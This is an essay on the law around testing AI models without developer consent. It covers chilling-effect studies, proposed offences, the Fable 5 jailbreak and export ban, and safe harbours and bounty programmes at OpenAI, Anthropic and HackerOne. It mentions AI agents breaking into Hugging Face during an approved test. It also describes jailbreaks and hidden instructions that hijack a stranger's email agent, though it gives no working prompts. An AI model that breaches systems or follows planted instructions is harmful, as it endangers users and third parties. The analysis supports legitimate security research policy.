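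Some participants had found security flaws and told nobody. Three said they had been offered "life-changing money" for such flaws and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets*. The post says this stockpiling is happening "at scale", but interviews with 36 people cannot show that. Park and Thomas chose people because they had faced legal risk, so their sample cannot show what proportion of all researchers have had similar experiences. The interviews do show that all four steps of the chilling effect sometimes happen, and that some people carry on regardless.

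In an earlier study, Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked twenty security researchers how they chose which projects to pursue or avoid. The first few participants suggested others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. This is a sensible way to reach people who are nervous about talking, but the participants may know each other and have heard the same stories.

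*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports on an online survey with 112 respondents, 90 of them security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 52 percent had received a legal threat. Among all respondents who had received one, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. But 44 percent of the whole sample said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting.

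None of these figures measures how much the law deters research. Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey on their own sites and on social media, and people who had been threatened may have been more willing to respond. The 44 percent includes people who feared criminals, some of whom had threatened violence. The 63 percent covers only work that people had already done or begun, so it leaves out studies they never started.

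The findings about contracts and university lawyers probably apply well to AI research. Some of Park and Thomas's participants study online platforms, which may be closer to AI research than hunting for software flaws is. Like platform research, a bias audit of an AI system requires an account and may produce findings that embarrass a powerful company. The findings about fear of prison apply less well. One of Park and Thomas's participants had spent many months in custody, whereas no AI tester is publicly known to have been prosecuted. But security researchers benefit from the Justice Department's charging policy and a copyright exemption that may not cover tests for bias, so some AI researchers have less protection.

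### Evidence that researchers carry on

Many people publish jailbreaks. The paper by Longpre and colleagues cites about twenty studies that probed released models or tried to defend them, most of them from 2023. Several of its authors had written such studies under their own names. Companies' terms did not stop this research, but this doesn't show how many more studies there would have been under better rules.

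The law has also become less threatening in some ways. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, write that the risks from hacking law, copyright law and terms of service are now better understood and in some respects "considerably improved". They are more concerned about fraud laws, which could matter to someone who opens accounts with invented details, as in Case C. But Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers do not know whether the improvements will last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. Even a small chance of prosecution may deter someone whose career it could end.

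Some deterrence is also useful. Developers have good reason to discourage fraud, and a researcher who drops a plan to send hidden instructions to a stranger's email agent, as in the second version of Case D, has made the right decision. If an interview records only an "abandoned project", readers may not be able to tell whether it was a project like that or a bias audit.

Researchers also drop projects for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a lack of money or a model that changes halfway through. The team that tested Baidu's chatbot Ernie cut back its jailbreak attempts because of account suspensions. The evidence that losing access hinders AI testing is stronger than the evidence that fear of prosecution does. Changing the criminal law might therefore help less than researchers hope, at least while developers can still close researchers' accounts.

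### Measuring research that never happened

To measure the chilling effect, someone would have to find out about studies before researchers abandon them. They could recruit a broad sample of people who might test AI models, ask every few months what tests they were considering, and follow up on each one. The sample would have to include people who later left the field. University ethics boards and legal offices could also share anonymised records of which proposals researchers changed or withdrew, and why.

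To separate the effect of legal risk from other causes, a study would need to compare a developer that changed its rules with rivals that did not. Suppose a developer starts to permit jailbreaking, and the number of published tests of its models rises from 40 to 60 a year. If tests of rival models rise from 40 to 50 over the same period, the new rule might explain about ten of the extra tests. Researchers could try this comparison using OpenAI's decision in early 2024 to extend its protection for researchers to "academic model safety research". But researchers also tend to test popular models, so a successful product launch could produce the same increase.

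An experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could invite researchers to propose tests, then randomly promise some that it would not sue them, others that it would not close their accounts, others both, and the rest neither. Comparing how many tests each group completed would show which promise mattered more. Fear of prosecution would be harder to study, because no company can promise that the government will not bring charges. A study could instead give free legal advice to randomly chosen researchers, though the advice might make some of them more cautious. A cheaper option would be to describe an imaginary project to researchers under different rules and ask whether they would do it, but people do not always act as they say they would.

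Counting abandoned studies would still not show how much the public had lost. The public loses far more when nobody checks whether a widely used medical assistant leaks patients' records than when nobody repeats a well-known jailbreak. Independent reviewers would need to judge whether each abandoned test would have been lawful, safe and likely to teach anyone something new, without knowing why researchers had dropped it.

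## Should testing without consent be a crime in itself?

Most of the laws that worry AI testers were written for other purposes, such as stopping computer break-ins and film piracy. Legislators could also make it a crime to test a model without the developer's consent, even if the tester did so without breaking into a system or harming anyone. No country or US state appears to have such an offence. No bill to create one appears in English-language sources, which cover the United States best.

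### The nearest laws and bills

American legislators have mostly aimed at developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the advocacy group disclose.io in August 2026, reviewed bills from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. All ten bills regulate large developers, and none creates an offence for researchers. The group still expects some indirect harm to research, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request from a security specialist. At the federal level, the "kill switch" bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in exempts red-team tests in controlled conditions, according to The Next Web. The House bill on distillation would impose sanctions, not prison terms, on foreign copiers.

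Two state bills propose new AI felonies. As introduced in December 2025, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or homicide or to form an emotional relationship with someone. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) pointed out that this would cover ordinary features of nearly every major chatbot. BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025) lists the bill as passed in April 2026, though legislators may have narrowed it first. A researcher who trained a model to encourage suicide in order to study that behavior could have committed a felony under the original version, with or without the developer's consent.

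The other is Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025), which would punish anyone who possesses, develops, deploys or modifies an AI system with the intent to use it to commit another crime. The sentence would be eight years without parole, on top of any sentence for the other crime. Supplying an AI system for someone else's crime would carry four years. The bill exempts police officers but not researchers. It went to the House Judiciary Committee in June 2025, and MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* (2025) records no later step.

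### The argument for an offence

No legislator seems to have argued for a consent offence in detail, but someone who wanted one could reason as follows.

1. Testing a capable model without consent can cause serious harm, or help other people cause it.
2. Account bans and lawsuits deter too little of this testing.
3. The developer is well placed to judge which tests are too dangerous.
4. A law can punish attackers without also punishing useful researchers.

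If all four premises are true, there is a good case for making testing without consent a crime. The third matters most in deciding what kind of crime it should be. Without it, there might still be reason to punish dangerous tests, but the developer's lack of consent would be an odd way to identify them.

### Is a jailbreak worse than a software bug?

Most testing without consent harms nobody. The researcher in Case B reads a dangerous answer and closes the window. When someone does cause harm, prosecutors can usually charge an existing offence. Attacking a hospital with malware that a jailbroken model wrote is still a hacking offence. US law also makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime.

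Supporters of a new offence can reasonably reply that punishing the attack afterwards may be too late now that models are so capable. An ordinary software bug typically gives an attacker a way into one program and often takes skill to exploit, whereas a universal jailbreak can unlock help with many kinds of harmful task. If the jailbreak is just a piece of text, anyone can copy and paste it, and the same text may work on several companies' models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

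People who want to do harm are already using jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help designing explosives and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

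Anthropic released Fable 5, a leading AI model, on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, in response to a single report of this jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable until July 1.

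It is less clear how dangerous the bypass was. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. A cybersecurity executive who saw the research said it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes, according to Ma (2026). CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published while the model was still offline, called the severity contested. The episode is good evidence that governments now treat a jailbreak as a possible emergency. But the known disruption came from the government's response, so the episode is only weak evidence that this jailbreak would have hurt anybody.

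Unlike many software makers, developers also run the model on their own computers, so a fix reaches every user at once. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

The first premise is therefore true of a small class of tests, those that find a broad and easily repeated way past the safeguards of a very capable model. Even then, most of the danger comes from publishing or using the method, and a tester who reports it privately makes the public safer. The method could still leak, or the tester could sell it, but that would be a good reason to forbid testing only if attackers would stop looking too. The British government's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to CNAS. Criminals may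 be less expert than the institute's staff, but they can spend more time looking.

### Who would be deterred

A banned user can often return with a new email address, and a hobbyist with no savings may not worry much about being sued for damages. The threat of a criminal record is more frightening, and police have powers that companies lack to identify anonymous users.

But many of the most dangerous users are abroad, and an American statute will not stop Boko Haram's members or state hackers from jailbreaking. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes a briefing for members of Congress that covered an attempt by Beijing-backed hackers to carry out a fully automated cyberattack with Claude. These groups already commit crimes that carry much longer sentences. The people most likely to obey a new law are those who publish under their own names and have careers to lose, and some security researchers already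 abandon projects over milder legal risks.

Some attackers are within reach of the police because they live in the country whose models they attack or travel there. The FBI was able to arrest Dmitry Sklyarov, the Russian programmer who worked on e-book locks, because he came to a conference in Las Vegas. A new offence could also let police step in before a domestic attacker has used the model's answers, when it may be hard to prove an attempt at any particular crime.

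That is a fair argument for punishing people who prepare attacks, but a weak one for criminalising everyone who tests without consent, because most of the additional people covered are not preparing attacks. Nobody appears to have shown that the broader offence would deter more attackers than researchers, and what is known about the two groups suggests it would deter more researchers.

### The developer as judge

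A developer knows a lot that outsiders don't. It can see the account's history, knows what the model could do without safeguards, and may already be repairing the flaw. The Fable 5 episode gives some support to the developer's judgment. Anthropic first described the bypass as potentially narrow, and later tests were consistent with that, though Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in putting the product back on sale.

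A consent rule would give developers control over criticism of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers that grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have an incentive to play down the results. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both writers know the system from the inside, but they also have an interest in changing it.

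Refusing consent can also help a company keep evidence against it out of court. 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI* recounts how record companies got the music generators Suno and Udio to recreate copyrighted songs to show what the tools had trained on. If testing without consent were a crime, a developer could forbid such tests in its terms, and its opponents would have to give up the evidence or commit a crime to get it. The Federation of American Scientists argues on national security grounds that Congress should support independent research, because technology companies should not be taken at their word about whether their systems can produce malware.

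Supporters could answer that owners don't normally have to justify whom they let in. A householder can turn away a visitor for a silly reason, and the visitor who stays is still trespassing. This is probably their best reply, and it works for Case F, where the researcher uses a key that nobody offered. It is weaker for customers. Orin Kerr, the computer crime scholar, argued to the Supreme Court that people with accounts generally expect to be free to use them, and see written restrictions as matters of contract (Kerr (2020), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*).

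A developer's consent is also a poor indicator of whether a test is dangerous. OpenAI had approved the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An offence of testing without the developer's consent would not have covered that test, but it would cover a university's harmless bias audit if the developer's terms forbade it. The third premise is true to the extent that developers are well informed, but that is a reason to hear their evidence, not to let them decide whose testing is a crime.

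### Terms that change without notice

The fourth premise requires a law that people can understand before they act. In an article on the meaning of "access" and "authorization", Kerr (2003) warned that courts in a series of civil cases had interpreted hacking statutes so broadly that they seemed to criminalise breaches of contract. Kerr's 2020 brief in *Van Buren* gives a deliberately absurd example from 2008, when Kerr announced new terms for a law blog that barred anyone who had ever been to Alaska or whose middle name was Ralph. If written terms define the crime, anyone who owns a computer can make rules like these, and federal prosecutors can enforce them.

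Kerr thought judges would then have two bad options. They could treat every deliberate breach of terms as a crime, in which case most internet users would commit several crimes a day. Or they could decide case by case which terms were important enough, and people would learn what the law was only after someone had gone on trial.

Prosecutors had already tried this theory once. Lori Drew, a mother in Missouri, helped run a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy, which was used to befriend and then reject a 13-year-old girl. The girl killed herself. Missouri's prosecutors found no crime to charge, but federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged Drew under the CFAA because the profile broke the site's rule against false information. A jury convicted her of three misdemeanours, and the government asked for three years in prison.

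In 2009 the judge threw out the convictions because that reading would make the CFAA too vague. *United States v. Drew* explains that people don't expect a breach of contract to be a crime and could not tell which breaches counted. The website's owner would in effect define the offence, and MySpace could change its terms just by posting new ones. The girl had also broken MySpace's terms, because members had to be at least 14. Kerr, who worked unpaid on Drew's defence, concludes that such a law lets the government prosecute "anyone the government thinks needs prosecuting".

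If testing without consent had been a crime when SpaceXAI tightened its exception for testers in August 2026, anyone still relying on the company's informal permission could have been committing an offence.

The vagueness objection is very strong against an offence that just refers to the developer's terms, but much weaker against one with its own definitions. The judge in Drew's case was considering an old law that doesn't mention contracts. Legislators could write a new law that describes the forbidden conduct, for instance defeating a safeguard against help with biological weapons, and requires that the tester had received a personal written warning. Kerr's brief is consistent with this approach, since it argues that Congress, not the courts, should decide what is a crime. But the developer would still have some control over who could be prosecuted, because it would choose whom to warn.

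An attacker and a researcher may type the same prompt. This difficulty is not decisive, because prosecutors often have to infer purpose from what people did before and afterwards. Someone who reported a jailbreak the same day looks different from someone who spent the evening asking about a particular building's ventilation. Purpose is harder to infer in cases between these two, such as a hobbyist who kept no notes and told nobody. A researcher in that position might have to go through a trial even if it ended in acquittal.

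### Free speech

No court has settled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers AI testing. The *Memorandum Opinion* in *Sandvig* ended that case without deciding the free speech question.

The closest appeal ruling favours the government. Matthew Green, a computer science professor, and an inventor argued that Section 1201's ban on circumvention stifled fair use and restricted speech in advance, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge in August 2024, holding that the section regulates conduct, not speech, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*. A prosecutor would say the same about a ban on defeating a model's safeguards. The defendant could reply that breaking a digital lock involves more than asking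 a question, and that a ban on prompts about particular subjects restricts speech because of its content. American courts are much more suspicious of laws that do that.

Publication has better legal protection than testing. According to the 2022 appeal decision on FindLaw, the trial court in Green's case had thought a planned book on circumvention was unlikely to break the law because its purpose was educational. A paper that explains how a class of jailbreaks works is similar, but a post containing a tested prompt that produces weapon instructions, with advice on using it, is closer to supplying a tool. This is a problem for supporters of a new offence, because publication is usually what makes a jailbreak dangerous and is also what the government would find hardest to punish.

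Another comparison is with the laws some farming states have passed against undercover investigations, which punish people who lie to gain access, as the researcher in Case C does. The Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held such laws unconstitutional, but the Eighth upheld Iowa's in 2024, according to Colwell's *Fielding the Truth* (2026). The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Eighth Circuit Reverses District Court* explains that Iowa's legislators had added an intent requirement to the trespass law after activists challenged an earlier law. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the Eighth Circuit reasoned that this requirement limits punishment to people who mean to cause harm, whatever their opinions.

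An intent requirement would therefore help an AI offence survive a constitutional challenge, at least in the Eighth Circuit, but it would not necessarily protect critics. Iowa's law counts economic harm to a farm's business, and an activist who wants customers to stop buying the farm's products arguably intends that harm. An AI law with the same definition of harm could apply to a journalist who tests a chatbot hoping to show that parents should cancel their subscriptions.

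The free speech argument is weaker in Britain and the rest of Europe, where human rights law allows restrictions on expression that are necessary and proportionate. A blanket ban on testing might fail that standard, but a narrow offence with a research defence would probably meet it.

### Five designs compared

Legislators who accept only some of the four premises could still choose among five options. The first makes it a crime to test a model in a way the developer has forbidden. The second punishes testing only if the tester intends to harm someone. The third applies to people who cause serious harm to others or recklessly risk it. The fourth requires a government licence for a short list of high-risk tests, such as trying to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, and punishes people who run them without one. The fifth leaves the law as it is.

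To compare the designs, it helps to first decide which of the six cases deserve punishment. A reasonable standard is that the tester must have entered a system they had no right to enter, or have harmed or seriously endangered someone other than the developer. By that standard, Case F and the second version of Case D should be crimes. Case C is debatable, because the developer has personally shut the researcher out but a lawsuit might be enough. In the table, "left alone" means the design rightly ignores the case, except in Case C, where either result is defensible.

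| Case | Should it be a crime? | 1. No consent | 2. Intent to harm | 3. Actual or risked harm | 4. Licence for high-risk tests | 5. No new offence (US law now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hiring audit | No | Wrongly caught if the terms forbid it | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| B: jailbreak from a valid account | No | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Left alone if the results stay private | Wrongly caught if the subject is on the list | Probably left alone |
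| C: new account after a ban | Debatable | Caught | Left alone | Left alone | Caught if the subject is on the list | Serious risk of prosecution |
| D: test mailbox | No | Wrongly caught unless a bounty covers it | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Probably left alone |
| D: stranger's mailbox | Yes | Caught, unless the developer agreed | Missed unless taking files counts as harm | Caught | Missed unless the list includes it | Probably caught, but untested |
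| E: large-scale extraction | No | Wrongly caught | Left alone unless lost business counts as harm | Left alone unless private data comes out | Left alone | Unsettled |
| F: leaked key or server break-in | Yes | Caught | Missed | Missed unless the tests endanger others | Missed unless the tests are on the list | Caught |

Each of the first four designs would add to existing law, so a researcher in Case F would face a CFAA charge even under a design that doesn't cover that case. The designs should therefore be judged mainly by what they add, and the consent offence does badly on that measure. It would remove some doubt about Case C and the stranger's mailbox, but it would mainly expose to prosecution the people in Cases A, B and E and the researcher with the test mailbox, none of whom should be criminals.

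An intent offence would not affect most of the six cases, because the researchers in them do not want to hurt anybody. It would be meant to catch someone who types the same prompts while planning an attack. Scholars have already made related proposals. In *Criminalizing Hacking, Not Dating*, Thaw (2013) proposed reconstructing the CFAA's intent requirement, and Kilovaty would reserve criminal law for a limited subset of prompt attacks, with malicious code as the main example.

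Michigan's bill shows how an intent offence can go wrong, because the intended crime can be any crime, however minor. Suppose a researcher builds an AI agent to open new accounts after a ban, and a court decides that this is unauthorised access. The researcher could then face eight years in prison over a minor hacking offence, despite meaning no harm. An intent offence should require intent to cause serious physical harm or to damage other people's systems, and should exclude harm to a company's reputation.

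The third design fits the dangers best and is the hardest to write. It would cover the stranger's mailbox, and could cover someone who publishes a broad, working jailbreak for a very capable model without warning anyone, if the courts allowed that. Such a law would need a way to measure risk. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The Fable 5 bypass would score low on added ability, though officials had thought it serious enough for export controls. If the government and the developer can disagree that much, a graduate student could not be expected to predict what a jury would think. The offence should therefore require the person to have known of a serious risk, and reporting a flaw privately to the developer or the government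 should never count as creating such a risk.

A harm offence should apply to developers as well, because it would be strange to imprison an outsider for a risk that a company is free to take. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, want new legislation to close gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. They note that ordinary precautions such as stronger sandboxes could have prevented or reduced the damage at Hugging Face.

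Licensing answers the objection to letting developers judge who may test their systems, since a public body would decide instead. Britain's scheme for testing whether AI can generate illegal images provides a model, at least on paper. Wybitul (2025) proposes a technical counterpart, in which the system sorts each answer into a risk category and releases it only to users with the right verification, such as proof that they work for a suitable institution. Developers could adopt this without any new criminal offence, and bypassing the identity check would look much more like unauthorised access than rewording a prompt does.

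Testers would need a licence before they start, but they don't always know what they will find. Someone checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice may find a jailbreak that also produces weapon instructions. Licensing would also slow urgent work, and it could exclude hobbyists, as the accreditation rule in Britain's hacking proposal would. Licensing is easiest to defend where the output itself is illegal or could help someone kill many people.

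Leaving the law alone avoids all these mistakes, but it doesn't solve two problems. Nobody knows whether hidden instructions that hijack a stranger's agent count as access to that person's computer, and a person can carelessly publish a very dangerous jailbreak without clearly committing a crime. Legislators could fix the first problem without mentioning the developer's consent, by stating in the hacking statute that someone who plants such instructions is responsible for the access they cause. For the second, CNAS recommends a standing government process to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, grade its severity and authorise disclosure. It would make sense to try that before creating a crime, because without it a researcher with a dangerous finding may have nobody to report it to except a company that doesn't reply.

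## Safe harbours offered by AI companies

AI developers can protect researchers without waiting for legislators by promising in advance not to punish testing that meets certain conditions. Many companies already do this for people who look for ordinary security flaws. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI developers for both a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for it.

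The paper came out with an open letter to the companies, and more than 350 people signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI. The legal part of the paper's proposal resembles an earlier one from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, which wanted legal protection for academics and journalists who study social media platforms. Platforms had suspended researchers' accounts and sent them cease-and-desist letters.

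### What the 2024 proposal asks for

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else took the researcher to court, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had listed, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy.

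Under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, researchers would not have to qualify in advance. The proposal adopts the Knight Institute's principle that protection should depend on people's conduct rather than their identity, so a hobbyist could start testing on the same terms as a professor. If a dispute arose later, the researcher would have to show that they had followed the rules. A researcher who misread a rule would still face some risk, but the proposal is much better than what Anthropic and Meta offered in 2024, when both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider ending that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

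A technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a developer must quickly decide whether to close a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies could vet researchers beforehand. Each organisation would get its own API keys, choose who used them and be responsible for any misuse. They propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which developers already give computing credits to researchers. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

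Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers might accept only a few partners and exclude the more critical ones. Universities might also be too careful. Many researchers already find that their university's lawyers protect the university first, and those lawyers would have more reason to refuse a risky project if the university were responsible for it. An artist like Reid Southen, whom Midjourney repeatedly banned, might not find an organisation willing to vouch for them.

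The paper also suggests that developers unwilling to let outsiders decide who gets access should improve their appeals process. A developer would publish its criteria, reply within a fixed time, give reasons, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. Ideally, independent reviewers would check the decisions. They would need a way to find researchers' appeals among the others, since Anthropic alone received about 200 appeals a day in the second half of 2024. Longpre and colleagues sketch a system that would help, in which researchers register their plans before they start.

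In 2025 Longpre and others followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can reproduce and sort them more easily, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and come with a legal safe harbour, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters for jailbreaks because the same prompt may work on several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

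### HackerOne's standard wording

The bug bounty company HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations behind its safe harbour for AI research, which it published in January 2026 for other companies to adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* first declares that good-faith AI research is "authorized activity". The promises that follow cover systems the company owns or controls, and research that someone reports to it "while this program is active". A researcher whose tests find nothing wrong would therefore be wise to report that too. It is unclear what happens to a researcher who is halfway through a study when the company ends the programme.

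The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it. The statement doesn't define the limit, but presumably a researcher can jailbreak the model only for a study.

In the next clause, the company promises not to take legal action against the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the system. The promise not to report goes further than the wording Longpre and colleagues suggested. It is useful because a complaint from the company is a likely way for prosecutors to hear about a test.

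If someone else brings legal action against a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith, but only if the researcher asks and the company has the information. Such a statement could help a defendant a good deal, but neither this commitment nor the 2024 proposal requires companies to pay legal costs.

HackerOne's definition of good faith covers any "unintended outcome", so it includes bias and false answers as well as security flaws. It also lists examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as copying an AI system "to create a competing product or service". That wording helps the researcher in Case E, who extracts data to learn what a model contains rather than to build a rival. But the list also includes "exfiltration of sensitive data", which could exclude the researcher's work if the model outputs people's private details.

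None of these commitments includes a technical safe harbour. A company that waives its terms gives up its usual reason for closing a researcher's account, but it doesn't promise to keep the account open, lift rate limits or hear an appeal. HackerOne says that adopting the safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. A company could therefore advertise protection for AI research while its bounty rules still excluded jailbreaks, and researchers would have to work out which document applied.

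Companies appear to have been slow to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to choose the AI version. When HackerOne (2026) launched the AI version, it named Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the new wording. No leading developer appears to have announced since then that it has adopted it. In HackerOne's record of the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026, the entry for the AI safe harbour is blank. The blank entry is weak evidence by itself that Anthropic has not adopted the safe harbour, but the policy also excludes jailbreaks, which suggests the same conclusion.

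### What the developers promise now

On paper, OpenAI has gone further than most. It extended its safe harbour to model safety research after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In July 2024, the rules of its security bounty offered no payment for jailbreaks but gave "Safe Harbor protection" to "model issues research" that followed the policy. They also authorized researchers "to perform testing in compliance with this policy" and took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflicted. Researchers could use only their own accounts and had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

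Relying on that wording today without asking OpenAI first would be risky. In June 2026, OpenAI's disclosure policy contained no safe harbour of its own and referred readers to the bounty page for the rules. OpenAI's usage policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher could argue that the bounty rules take precedence, if that clause still exists, but could lose their account if OpenAI disagreed.

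In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws. It covers hidden instructions that hijack someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and the announcement doesn't promise any legal protection. OpenAI's usage policy forbids circumventing safeguards to extract hidden reasoning, so the company is offering to pay for the results of research that its general rules forbid. The bounty ought to state plainly that participants have permission.

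Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if it decides that the researcher made a good-faith effort, within its rules, to find and disclose a technical flaw. It can change the policy at any time. Flaws already disclosed remain under the old version, but a researcher who has found a flaw and not yet reported it has no such assurance.

OpenAI and Anthropic both invite some people to jailbreak their models. Applicants to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty* give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's model safety bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers too, but Johnson reports that the company commissions their work and may use some members for only five to ten hours a year.

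| Programme | Who can take part | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (2024 rules) | Anyone who follows the rules | No reward, but research had safe-harbour protection |
| OpenAI safety bounty (2026) | The public, by application | Excluded, though hijacked agents are covered |
| OpenAI biology bounty (2026) | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | Covered, under a non-disclosure agreement |
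| Anthropic bug bounty (2026) | Anyone who follows the rules and is not under US sanctions | Excluded |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic selects | Covered, under a non-disclosure agreement |

These programmes are useful, and a developer has good reason to know who is trying to get help with biological weapons from its models. But they are a poor substitute for independent research, because the developer chooses the testers, the subject and often what they can publish. Testers are not third-party researchers in the usual sense if the developer pays them.

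Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. OpenAI explained in 2024 that safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for each one, since a company could receive thousands of variations on the same prompt, but it doesn't justify denying legal protection to the people who report them. Such protection places little burden on the company, and OpenAI's 2024 rules extended it to research that was not eligible for a reward.

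The other large companies have also concentrated on security. Google announced its first bounty for generative AI in October 2023 (Richardson and Hansen, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, 2023). In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that existing safe harbours, including those of Google and Meta, mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing subsidiary, makes an unusually clear promise in its bug bounty policy. It will not pursue "civil or criminal action" or notify the police over good-faith violations of the policy, and it treats research that follows the policy as authorised under the CFAA and California's hacking law.

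### Permission and promises in criminal law

A developer's permission to test a system and its promise not to sue over testing have different effects in a criminal case. Lack of authorisation is part of the CFAA offence, so a prosecutor can't prove the offence if the developer gave permission beforehand and the test stayed within it. A promise not to sue concerns only what the developer will do afterwards. The access may still have been unauthorised, and the promise doesn't bind the government.

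Anthropic's wording is mostly a promise of the second kind. A defendant could argue that a company has obviously given permission if it publishes rules for testing its systems and pays people who follow them. That is a good argument, and I expect most judges would accept it for flaws that the programme covers.

 It doesn't help someone who jailbreaks a model, because Anthropic excludes that testing from the policy.

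A developer's permission can also protect researchers under other laws. A developer that owns the software can authorise researchers to bypass its locks, so Section 1201 would not prohibit them from doing so. In Britain, a public statement addressed to every good-faith researcher could count as consent. British researchers should check that the company has ruled out criminal action as well as civil claims, because a company can start a private prosecution in England or Wales.

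A developer's later forgiveness does not change whether a researcher's access was authorised when it happened, though prosecutors may lose interest in the case without the developer's help. If a researcher follows every rule during the test but publishes after 60 days instead of 90, a prosecutor could argue that the testing no longer complied with OpenAI's 2024 rules, which authorised only testing "in compliance with this policy". A court should reject that argument, because the researcher had permission at the time of the access. Developers could prevent the problem by stating which rules limit access and which only govern later conduct.

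Even clear permission covers only the developer's own systems and rights. HackerOne warns in its statement that it does not bind third parties, and no company can authorise the creation of illegal images.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

The legal safe harbour would not protect criminals who call themselves researchers, though developers can reasonably worry that some will try this. It protects only people who obey the law, avoid harm and report what they find, and someone who used a jailbreak to plan an attack would fail all of these conditions. The developer could still sue them, and the police could still investigate.

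The objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour. A company can wait to sue until the facts are clear, but an attacker who keeps an account for another week may get what they need in that time. The danger is real, since Anthropic found that fraudsters running distillation campaigns had exploited its security research programmes and educational accounts.

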